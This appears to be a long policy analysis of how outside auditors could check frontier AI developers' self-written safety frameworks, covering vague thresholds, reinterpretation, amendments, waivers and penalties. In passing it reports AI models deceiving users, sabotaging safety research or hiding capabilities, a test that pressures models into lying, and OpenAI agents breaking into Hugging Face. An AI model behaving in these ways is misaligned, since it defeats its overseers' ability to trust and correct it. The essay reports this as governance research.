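Suppose a developer promises not to release a model above a certain threshold without extra safeguards. Its model scores 62% on a 100-question test of hazardous laboratory knowledge, and the developer releases it without those safeguards.

The developer has broken its rule if the threshold is 50%, but has complied if it is 70%. The model and the danger are the same in both cases, so the auditor's conclusion depends on a number that management chose.

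Now suppose that the framework has no number and requires the safeguards if the model offers "significant uplift". Untrained people with a search engine score 55% on the test, and experts score 75%. One auditor thinks that seven points over a search engine would make little difference to an attacker. Another considers the gain significant because it is about a third of the gap between the untrained group and the experts. Since two honest auditors can read the same evidence and disagree in this way, an accountant under the PCAOB's rules should not have accepted the job.

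A numerical threshold also needs rules for how to apply it. If a model scores 62% on 100 questions, the margin of error is about 9.5 points at the 95% confidence level, so its true rate could lie anywhere between roughly 52% and 72%. That is above a threshold of 50%, but may or may not be above 70%. The testers might also let the model try each question five times and count its best answer, which could raise the score to 74%. The rule therefore has to state how many attempts count and whether the company goes by the score itself or the top of the range, because a company that decides this after seeing the result is in effect choosing its threshold then.

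None of this helps to decide whether the threshold should be 50% or 70%. That decision requires evidence about how test scores relate to what people can do in a laboratory, and an auditor who only checks compliance has no reason to look for it.

### Real clauses

METR collected the wording of twelve frameworks in December 2025. Some developers have since rewritten theirs, but the clauses show what an auditor has to work with:

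| Developer and clause (2025 wording) | What an auditor can use | What she can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with tools available in 2021 | A fixed date for the comparison | How much is meaningful |
| Anthropic: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction | An example of such a background, an undergraduate science degree | How much is significant |
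| Google DeepMind: uplift that causes additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Reference scenarios and a comparison without generative AI | How to get from a test result to expected harm |
| Meta: would "uniquely enable" a listed threat scenario | Detailed scenarios | What else an attacker could have used |
| xAI: the model lies less than half of the time on a named test | A named test and a number | Whether the number is anywhere near safe |

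The most common weakness of company-written standards is that their criteria are hard to measure. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the science is young, which is a fair reason for a company to prefer them. An auditor can still check whether Microsoft followed its procedure for classifying a model, but would struggle to confirm that the classification was correct.

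The clauses from OpenAI and Meta differ more in objectivity. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, so help that a rival's newer model already gives still counts towards the threshold, which pushes the company towards caution. If Meta reads "uniquely" to exclude anything that another company's model can do, its threshold becomes harder to reach each time a competitor releases a dangerous model. Under that reading, three companies with equally capable models could each conclude that theirs was not unique.

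xAI's clause is the easiest to audit and probably the least reassuring. The test, called MASK, puts a model under pressure to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set a limit of less than one dishonest answer in two. Any competent tester could confirm that a model lied 45% of the time and therefore passed. Measurable criteria can be very weak, and a developer that wants clean audits has a reason to prefer them.

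Whether a standard is complete is harder to judge from a single clause. According to METR, Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a risk that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others covered. An auditor who measured GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, only against the thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework might have reported that the company was free to release it.

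Procedural promises are much easier to audit, because an auditor can check dates and signatures. A developer could get a useful audit of these promises now, as long as the report included a disclaimer, like the defence contractors', that the auditor has no opinion on whether the thresholds are safe or whether management judged them correctly.

### When the author interprets the rule

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, and the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company did so without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. On that point, OpenAI interpreted its framework cautiously.

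Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the same framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides. The framework required special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, in case a model deceived its users, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

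OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. It also said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

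The critics disputed both steps. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the top scores on tests of completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests while it developed better ones.

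OpenAI's reading may be what its staff had always meant. Safeguards against a model acting on its own make more sense for a model that can do so for a long time, and a company that wanted to hide the issue would hardly have published its interpretation in the safety report. But outsiders could judge the rule's meaning only from its text, and OpenAI published the clarification along with the model that benefited from it. OpenAI had also written the rule, chosen the substitute tests and judged their results.

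An auditor would have had to choose a reading before examining any evidence. She would have needed only to check whether the safeguards existed under the Midas Project's reading, but under OpenAI's she would have had to judge long-range autonomy, which has no settled measure. She could have qualified her report, but only a body with authority over the text could have resolved the dispute. California's courts may eventually resolve it, because the state can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

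Much the same argument came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to him to meet the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, and he asked whether OpenAI disputed that. The head of the Midas Project thought a plain reading supported Calvin. OpenAI's August announcement about the Critical level concerned a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's critics had no way to get a ruling on the earlier model.

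### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms in the EU to have a compliance officer and to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The platforms partly define the duties that the auditors examine, because the Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks but doesn't specify how much harmful content an effective measure would remove, or how fast.

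The European Commission adopted detailed rules for these audits in October 2023. Each platform tells its auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. For each duty, the auditor then reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The comments can cover the platform's benchmarks. Suppose a platform aims to review complaints within ten days and does so. An auditor who considers ten days too slow can confirm that the platform met its target and criticise the target in the same report.

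Two papers raised concerns about this arrangement before the platforms published their first audits in November 2024, so their warnings are predictions about incentives, not measurements of what auditors did. *Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) examined the draft law and warned that platforms with so much economic power could capture the auditors they paid. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) expected the large accounting firms to dominate the work and to turn open questions about harm to society into standard checklists.

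The European design is still better than a private audit of a safety framework. A statute imposes the duty, so a platform can't escape it by adopting a weak benchmark, and the Commission can reject a benchmark that the auditor accepted. An American AI developer's auditor could comment on a threshold in the same way, but no regulator would be responsible for reviewing the comments.

### The case for letting companies write rules

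Coglianese and Lazer (2003) gave this kind of regulation its usual name in *Management-Based Regulation*. Governments can tell companies what technology to use, which works if the companies are similar and the best method is known. They can also set a required result, such as a maximum level of pollution, if inspectors can measure it. Coglianese and Lazer argue that when companies vary and results are hard to measure, it may be better to require each company to study its own risks, write a plan and follow it.

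Frontier AI fits that description well. Developers know more about their models than any regulator, the methods change several times a year, and nobody can measure a catastrophe before it happens. A fixed legal threshold based on a test from 2024 would be useless by now, because newer models would pass the test easily whether or not they were dangerous.

Meat processors in the United States have worked under such rules since the late 1990s. Each plant lists the points at which bacteria could survive or spread, sets a limit for each, such as a cooking temperature, and records whether it stays within them. Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared factories in states that did and did not require companies to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Releases fell further in the states that required planning, even though the factories did not have to meet a target.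 States that pass such laws may differ in other ways, and the factories reported their own releases, so the true effect could be smaller.

But in both cases, outsiders could compare the plan with measured results. The meat rules came with government tests for salmonella, so an inspector could find contaminated beef from a plant with perfect records. Factories had to publish how many pounds of chemicals they released, so Bennear could study whether the planning worked. AI developers' plans have no comparable measurements, at least for the rare disasters that matter most.

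### Symbolic compliance

American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left employers to work out what compliance looked like. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, describes how they responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These were visible signs of respect for the law, but an employer could have all of them and still hire and promote much as before.

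In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues later analysed 1,024 federal decisions on employment discrimination. They found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked, so companies had in effect helped to write the law that applied to them. Judges deferred most when a case depended on features of an organisation that they could not observe directly.

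Krawiec criticized cosmetic compliance, in which companies adopt structures to reduce their liability. Edelman adds that cosmetic compliance doesn't require bad faith. Personnel managers may have believed in their grievance procedures, and judges may have thought they were respecting professional practice. A court deciding what counts as an adequate safety test could similarly look at what most developers do, which they might have copied from each other.

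*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined 708 private workplaces over three decades and found that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black employees in management, whereas making particular people responsible for increasing it was more effective. The researchers could compare these measures because employers had to report the make-up of their workforces to the government.

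The two literatures agree more than their reputations suggest. Plans that companies write for themselves do some good when outsiders can measure the results, but tend to become symbolic when judges and inspectors can see only the plan. Frontier safety frameworks mostly fall into the second category. Developers could improve this a little by publishing figures such as the number of security incidents and the share of safety tests finished before launch, but those figures measure the danger only indirectly.

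### Letting auditors judge the rule

One remedy is to have the auditor assess the threshold as well as the company's compliance with it. In the invented example, she could then object that 70% is too high. But she needs criteria for this too. If every audit firm uses its own idea of a safe threshold, the power to set the rule only passes from the developer to a firm the developer pays.

It would be safer for the auditor to separate the two opinions, giving a formal conclusion on the procedural promises, where the criteria are good enough, and a reasoned critique of the thresholds without a pass or fail. The critique should go to people who can act on it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's thresholds allow it, so its members could use such a critique. At a developer without such a committee, the critique might do no more than embarrass management,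 and it would have to be published to do that.

The auditor should also list each place where her conclusion depends on the company's reading of its own text. It would be better to settle those readings in advance. American companies that are unsure how a tax rule applies to a planned deal can ask the tax authority for a ruling first. A developer's staff could similarly put an unclear clause to a board committee or an outside panel, and publish the answer before anyone tests the model. If OpenAI had asked in January whether the safeguards applied to a model without long-range autonomy, the answer would have looked less like an excuse.

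### Common standards

If developers shared one set of criteria, no developer could pass by choosing an easier test than its rivals. Outsiders could also compare results, which is why investors wanted common criteria for financial controls. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), says outside testing needs measurement standards to avoid becoming a "checkbox exercise". She would also require companies to fix the problems testers find, with clear responsibility for doing so.

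A common standard would be slow to develop. COSO's main comment period lasted 103 days, nearly as long as the 110 days between major AI models that Gomez and colleagues cite, and the final framework came out more than a year later. A process that slow could not keep up with thresholds tied to particular tests. A common standard could also spread a mistake to every company at once, whereas with twelve different frameworks the mistakes at least differ.

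Methods of measurement change more slowly than tests. A standard could fix how many attempts a model gets, which tools the testers give it, which people they compare it with and how they report the margin of error. Developers could keep their own thresholds for now. Readers would then know that a score of 62% meant the same thing at Google as at OpenAI, and a developer with a threshold of 70% would have to explain why its rival had chosen 50%.

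### A FINRA for AI

The leading developers have proposed to set standards together. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded regulator of brokers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body with other companies. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

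Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to reporting by The Information cited in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李).

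The authority would also work out how developers should fulfil their earlier voluntary promises, which could give someone other than OpenAI a say in what OpenAI's framework means. It is unclear how independent that person would be. The candidates for scientific adviser reportedly include Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR. Both know the subject extremely well. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list.

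FINRA is private, but a government agency, the SEC, oversees it at almost every step. To change a rule, FINRA generally files the text with the SEC, which publishes it, takes public comments, and approves or rejects it. A few kinds of change, such as changes to fees, take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

| | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
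|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | Yes, if they trade securities with the public | Undecided |
| Who approves rule changes? | Generally the SEC, after public comment | No government body |
| What happens to a member that breaks the rules? | Fines, suspension or expulsion, with appeal to the SEC | Not set out |
| Who examines members? | FINRA's own staff | Undecided; a government centre already tests some models |

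Oversight of this kind has mattered before. In 1994 two finance professors, Christie and Schultz, noticed that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more and cost investors money. The dealers' self-regulator, FINRA's predecessor, had not stopped them. The SEC investigated, censured it in 1996 and made it reform its governance and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement. If the planned AI authority neglected its members' offences in the same way, no agency could make it reform.

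李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, although the authority's standards could apply to them later. Until then, a strict standard would burden only the companies that volunteered for it, and they might loosen it to keep up with competitors that hadn't. But if the three founders made membership a practical necessity, they could write standards that only rich companies can afford to meet. Some people in the industry already fear this, especially for open models.

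The three companies could fix part of the design without waiting for the federal government. They could give people from outside the industry a majority of votes on the standards, publish every draft for comment and require the authority to explain in writing why it rejected an objection. Under the PCAOB's rules, an accountant can ordinarily assume that standards are suitable if a group of experts wrote them through such a process, but she can't assume this about standards from an ordinary industry association. She would then have a standard to audit against that no single developer could reinterpret on the day of a launch, though she would still have no regulator like the SEC to turn to if the members later voted to weaken it.

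## Changing the rules: amendments, exceptions and disclosure

A developer with its own framework can weaken it alone, whereas companies that share a standard have to agree before they can weaken it. If management loosens a rule the week before an audit, even an independent, skilled and well-funded auditor may find nothing to report.

### Four ways to change a rule

A hypothetical framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a 100-question test of hazardous biology. A new model answers 62 questions correctly, and the safeguards will take two months to build. Management wants to release the model now and has four ways to do so without openly breaking the rule.

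A developer whose rule forbids releasing any model that scores above 50% on a 100-question test has four ways to release one that scores 62%. It can amend the rule and raise the threshold to 70%. It can grant a waiver, which keeps the threshold at 50% but exempts this model. It can reinterpret the rule, for instance by deciding that selling access to business customers doesn't count as a release. Or it can change the test. The testers might drop 25 questions because anyone could answer them with a search engine. If the model got all 25 right, its score falls to 37 out of 75, or 49%.

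Each of these could be honest, and the 25 questions may really have been bad. But outsiders can spot an amendment by comparing two versions of a public document, whereas a waiver leaves the text unchanged, and a reinterpretation may exist only in a lawyer's email. A new way of measuring usually appears in technical papers that few directors read, and the company may not consider it a policy change. A law that covers only amendments therefore gives companies a reason to prefer the methods that are harder to detect.

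Anthropic's policy originally named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. In the policy's first year, testers replaced them with tasks they considered better, and Anthropic later acknowledged that one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That reason is sensible, but the change also lets staff alter a test without going through the amendment procedure.

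### Enron's waivers and Section 406

Enron's code of conduct barred officers from holding a stake in a business that dealt with the company, unless the chairman's office decided the arrangement would not hurt Enron. According to *Corporate Compliance Programs* (Gruenstein, 2019), the board waived the code's conflict-of-interest provisions three times for the finance chief, Andrew Fastow. The waivers let him run partnerships that traded with Enron, sometimes with his own subordinates on Enron's side of the deal.

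The directors knew they were making an exception and attached conditions. The chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer were to review every deal, and the audit committee was to review the deals once a year. According to the Senate subcommittee that investigated the board, these reviews were superficial, and the directors didn't find out how much Fastow had earned from the partnerships until October 2001, when he told them it was $45 million. Footnotes in Enron's accounts had mentioned a partnership run by a senior officer, but hardly anyone could follow them, and investors did not learn that the board had set aside the code.

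Congress responded with Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A listed company must disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and, if it has none, explain why. The SEC extended this requirement to the chief executive. If the company changes the code or waives it for one of these officers, it must tell the public within four business days under Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, the form companies use to report urgent news to investors. It must give the date and describe the amendment or waiver, and for a waiver it must also name the officer. It need not report technical or administrative amendments. It can disclose on its website instead of the form if it has told investors where to look.

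A company's code of ethics is the closest corporate precedent for a safety framework, because the company writes its own code. The SEC lists topics the code should cover but does not approve its wording or judge changes to it.

The SEC also requires companies to disclose an "implicit waiver", which occurs when an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code and the company fails to act within a reasonable time. Under a similar rule for safety frameworks, a developer would have to tell the public if its chief executive knew that testers had skipped a required biology test and the developer did nothing about it.

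Enron's directors might have hesitated to approve the partnerships if they had needed to publish Fastow's name within days, but disclosure would not have stopped them. It also doesn't stop a company from writing a code so loose that it never needs a waiver. *Placebo Ethics* (Rodrigues and Stegemoller, 2010) compared companies' disclosures of waivers with their disclosures of business dealings with their own executives. It found that companies rarely reported waivers even when such dealings took place, partly because many codes let the company approve a conflict of interest without calling it a waiver.

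Disclosure also depends on someone being able to act on it. Investors who dislike a waiver can sell their shares or vote against directors. People a dangerous model might harm usually have no such option, so a developer's disclosures need to reach someone with the power to respond, such as a regulator or an independent board committee.

### The London Whale

A bank's risk limits are not part of its ethics code, so Item 5.05 does not apply when the bank changes them or changes how it measures risk. JPMorgan Chase did both within two weeks in January 2012, as a US Senate subcommittee described in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

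The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One trader's positions were so large that rivals called him the London Whale. In the first three months of 2012, the face value of the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

The office had a value-at-risk limit of $95 million. Value at risk was the loss it should exceed on about one trading day in twenty. In mid-January the office went over its limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank's own limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million, in effect a waiver until the end of the month.

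An analyst in the office built a new value-at-risk model, and the bank's model reviewers, who did not work for the traders, approved it at the end of January. The new model cut the office's measured risk from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions had not changed. This put the office comfortably within its limit again, and the traders kept buying.

JPMorgan's own inquiry, which reported in January 2013, found that the office had pressed the reviewers to finish quickly and that they may have missed flaws as a result. Staff ran the new model through spreadsheets, copying figures in by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a default rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which halved the measured volatility. For example, if a rate rises from 4 to 6, the change of 2 is 40% of the average (5) but 20% of the sum (10).

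A different risk measure had given a much better warning. In early March it estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year under extreme conditions. The office's senior market risk officer dismissed the figure as "garbage", but by the end of 2012 the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the measure estimated an extreme case and was not a forecast. In May the bank abandoned the new value-at-risk model and restated the office's first-quarter average from $67 million to $129 million.

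The new model does not explain the whole loss. The office breached its various risk limits more than 330 times between January and April, and the traders mostly carried on, so they might have ignored the old value-at-risk figure too. But with the old model, the office would have spent most of the quarter above a limit that the bank's most senior executives had just been asked to raise, and someone would have had to keep approving the breach.

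Notifying a regulator did not help either. The bank notified the OCC of the January breach and predicted that the new model would cut the office's measured risk by 44%, but the OCC did not ask why. Silicon Valley Bank's managers made a similar change to their interest-rate model ten years later.

### How developers amend their frameworks

Anthropic has the clearest procedure. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

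At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the 2025 framework and leadership decides, while the legal department manages updates to the separate compliance document. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework provides for a review at least once a year, and sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is inadequate. Meta and xAI promise updates in their 2025 frameworks but describe little of the procedure for making them.

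| Framework | Who proposes changes | Who approves them | Who is consulted | Advance public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None required |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Not specified | Leadership | Safety Advisory Group | None required |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None required |
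| Meta (2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None required |
| xAI (August 2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None required |

A company may have an internal procedure for changing its framework even if the public version doesn't describe one. Google, for instance, has several councils that could approve an update. But an auditor can't check whether a company followed an unwritten procedure, and outsiders can't tell whether a change went to directors or only to the team that wanted it.

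Anthropic's amendment procedure also applies only to changes to the policy's text. The Responsible Scaling Officer can interpret that text without the board's approval, so if he and the chief executive wanted to avoid a board debate, reinterpreting the policy would be easier than amending it.

OpenAI's framework includes an exception, the clause about rivals' models that the company added in April 2025. OpenAI promised that before adjusting its safeguards under the clause, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Experts were divided over the revision, and Fortune reported that several praised OpenAI for publishing the update at all. An exception with conditions is better than one that executives improvise under pressure, but OpenAI decides whether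 it has met the conditions.

### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

According to Williams and Freund, the original version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with two sets of standards, one for what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and one for what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic writes of the second set that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

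The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it commits to itself is largest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious research projects on security, fuller logs of its AI development, and better tests of its safeguards. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but does not promise that its protections will meet the recommendation.

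Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can do less safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It had also concluded that lists of specific controls for future models were too rigid, and that a developer should instead have to argue that its protections are good enough.

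Anthropic kept some conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all such competitors are careful, it promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay if it can't. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation applies. Along with the Risk Reports, the rewrite introduced a public "roadmap" of safety goals, which are not firm commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to lower goals merely because it missed them.

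Under the new policy, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that other companies' models already pose similar risks. This is stricter than ordinary management approval because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't accept that argument on their own.

Critics objected to the loss of a fixed stopping point. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* that without one, danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Williams and Freund have some sympathy for the company's reasons but worry about how much it still judges for itself. The collective action argument is serious, but a company can use it at almost any time, because it will nearly always have a less careful competitor.

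On 10 February, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic determined that its newest model had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It nonetheless published the kind of report on sabotage risk that crossing the threshold would have required. A sceptic could conclude from the timing that the company changed the rule because it was about to constrain it. A defender could reply that a company learns what is wrong with a rule by nearing the point where it applies.

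Anthropic published its reasons for rewriting the policy, but gave the public no time to respond before the new version took effect. Its website has a marked-up comparison for each of the smaller revisions that followed, but not for the rewrite. The policy's changelog covers the rewrite, the largest change in the policy's history, in two sentences and a link to a separate post. A table showing whether the company had kept, changed or dropped each old commitment would have been more useful than a marked-up comparison, which would be hard to read for a complete rewrite.

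### When is a change only a clarification?

After the rewrite, Anthropic twice revised its definition of the threshold for automated AI research. The February text referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling the progress of AI itself or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, the company chose the first meaning. That threshold is harder to reach because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make AI improve twice as fast.

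The policy gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, so the effective scale of their models grows ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, so effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which computing power stops growing but AI tools raise the annual gain in efficiency from threefold to ninefold. Effective scale would have grown only threefold without the tools, so AI has doubled the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale. But ninefold growth is no faster than the growth before computing power stalled. Anthropic decided that this case would not count, because it wanted the threshold to capture progress that keeps accelerating.

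Both decisions are defensible, and both ruled out an interpretation under which Anthropic would have reached the threshold sooner. The company called the April changes "minor" on its website but acknowledged in the policy's changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes". Anthropic determined in November that it had met the threshold, which suggests that it was not trying to put the threshold out of reach. But a company that was trying to do so could use the same procedure just as easily, because it lets the policy's author decide which changes are minor.

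### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to the Californian law, though it requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reporting. Its rule on material changes follows California's.

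The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep a changelog explaining how and why they updated their framework, and to give the European AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming an update. They must also assess whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows what a framework based on the Code might look like, schedules this assessment at least once a year and whenever a material change could undermine the framework.

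| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the disclosure | Does it cover one-off exceptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 5.05 | Four business days | The public | Yes, including breaches the company ignores |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 30 days | The public | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Five business days | European AI Office | Partly, since assessments cover failures to follow the framework |

All of these deadlines start on the date of the change, so a developer could amend its framework, release a model and explain the amendment to Californians three weeks later.

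California's law also treats waivers and amendments differently. A developer that exempts one model from its framework has failed to comply with it and risks a fine. If the developer first changes the framework for all its models, it only has to publish the new text and a justification. The law therefore encourages companies to amend, which is more transparent but could permanently weaken a rule that would otherwise have been waived once.

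The American laws also do not clearly cover promises that Anthropic and OpenAI make only in their voluntary frameworks. Either company might be able to drop such a promise without having to explain the change to California, although both have usually explained their changes.

### The case for quick revision

Developers have good reasons to want short procedures. Anthropic found that its original three-month testing interval led teams to test often instead of testing well. Its first policy also specified how much computing power to use to draw out a model's abilities and how large a safety margin to leave below a threshold. The company later concluded that new research could make such methods obsolete and that nobody could yet calculate the margin with confidence. Following these rules for another year would have wasted effort that staff could have put into better tests.

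Many revisions also make a framework stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose every redaction in the public version. Delaying either change by two months would not have benefited anyone outside the company.

OpenAI needed new rules quickly in August 2026, when its models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds in a framework that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company tightened its safeguards while it was still rewriting the framework. A ban on changing rules during a model's review would have made no sense if it had prevented the company from tightening them.

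A company may also make vaguer promises if it can't easily retreat from them. Anthropic's early policy was unusually specific partly because the company expected to revise it. But dropping a specific promise when it becomes burdensome may do harm, because employees, customers and legislators may have relied on it.

### Safeguards that would still allow change

Most of these arguments support quick improvements and corrections. They give much weaker support for loosening a rule just before it applies to a finished model, so the safeguards can focus on that case.

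Any change to the rules should need approval from someone other than the people who want it. Anthropic's policy requires this for amendments. But Enron's board approved Fastow's waivers, and JPMorgan's independent reviewers approved the faulty model, so separate approval is not enough if the approver is in a hurry or hears only one side. Anthropic could require the trust's approval, instead of consultation, for any amendment that loosens a commitment, as it already does for some risk reports.

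A developer could publish a draft of a policy change 30 days before the change takes effect. Anthropic's experience suggests this would help. Readers noticed two unclear passages soon after the February rewrite of its policy, and the company corrected them five weeks later. With a comment period, it could have fixed both before anyone had to apply the policy. The public draft would have to omit some security details, but a regulator or the board's safety committee could still see them.

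A looser rule could take effect 60 days after approval, and a stricter one immediately. If JPMorgan had delayed its new model, the office would have had to reduce its positions or keep asking for temporary increases. Deciding what counts as looser is difficult because one revision may contain several changes. Anthropic's July 2026 update widened the company's duty to disclose redactions but reduced the number of employees who could see the full report. A company would need to classify each change separately and should treat doubtful cases as loosening.

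**No change while a model is under review.** Frontier developers nearly always have some model under review, so a general freeze would stop all amendments. A better rule would hold each model to the version of the standards in force when its final tests began. In May 2025, Anthropic changed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from many users getting past a model's filters, not from the few employees able to steal its weights. That may well be right, but under this safeguard the change would have applied only to later models. Anthropic would have had to meet the older standard for Claude Opus 4 or ask for a public waiver.

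Waivers should remain possible, because an old rule can turn out to be pointless or even dangerous. Independent directors could grant one for a single model and a fixed period, and the developer could publish the reasons within four business days, the same deadline that applies to waivers of a listed company's ethics code. Disclosure should also cover implicit waivers, so that executives can't avoid it by ignoring a breach.

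**An auditor's opinion on each change.** When an American listed company voluntarily changes an accounting method, it generally has to recalculate earlier years' results under the new method so that investors can compare them with current results. Its auditor must also give the SEC a letter stating whether the new method is preferable in the company's circumstances.

An AI auditor usually couldn't say whether a new threshold was better, because there are no agreed criteria. But for every amendment, reinterpretation or new test, she could apply the old and new versions to the developer's latest models and publish both results. In the biology example, she would report that the model scored 62% on the old test and 49% on the new one, and that it needed extra safeguards only under the old one. She would also need to see the 25 questions the testers had dropped and know when they had decided to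 drop them.

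## Personal certification, protected complaints and penalties

An auditor can report that a developer switched to an easier biology test, but the report changes little if nobody at the company loses anything by ignoring it. At a listed company, executives who sign false accounts can go to prison, employees who report fraud can sue if the company punishes them, and shareholders can sue directors who ignored warnings. AI developers face versions of some of these legal risks, though mostly for breaking promises they chose to make.

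### Signing for the accounts

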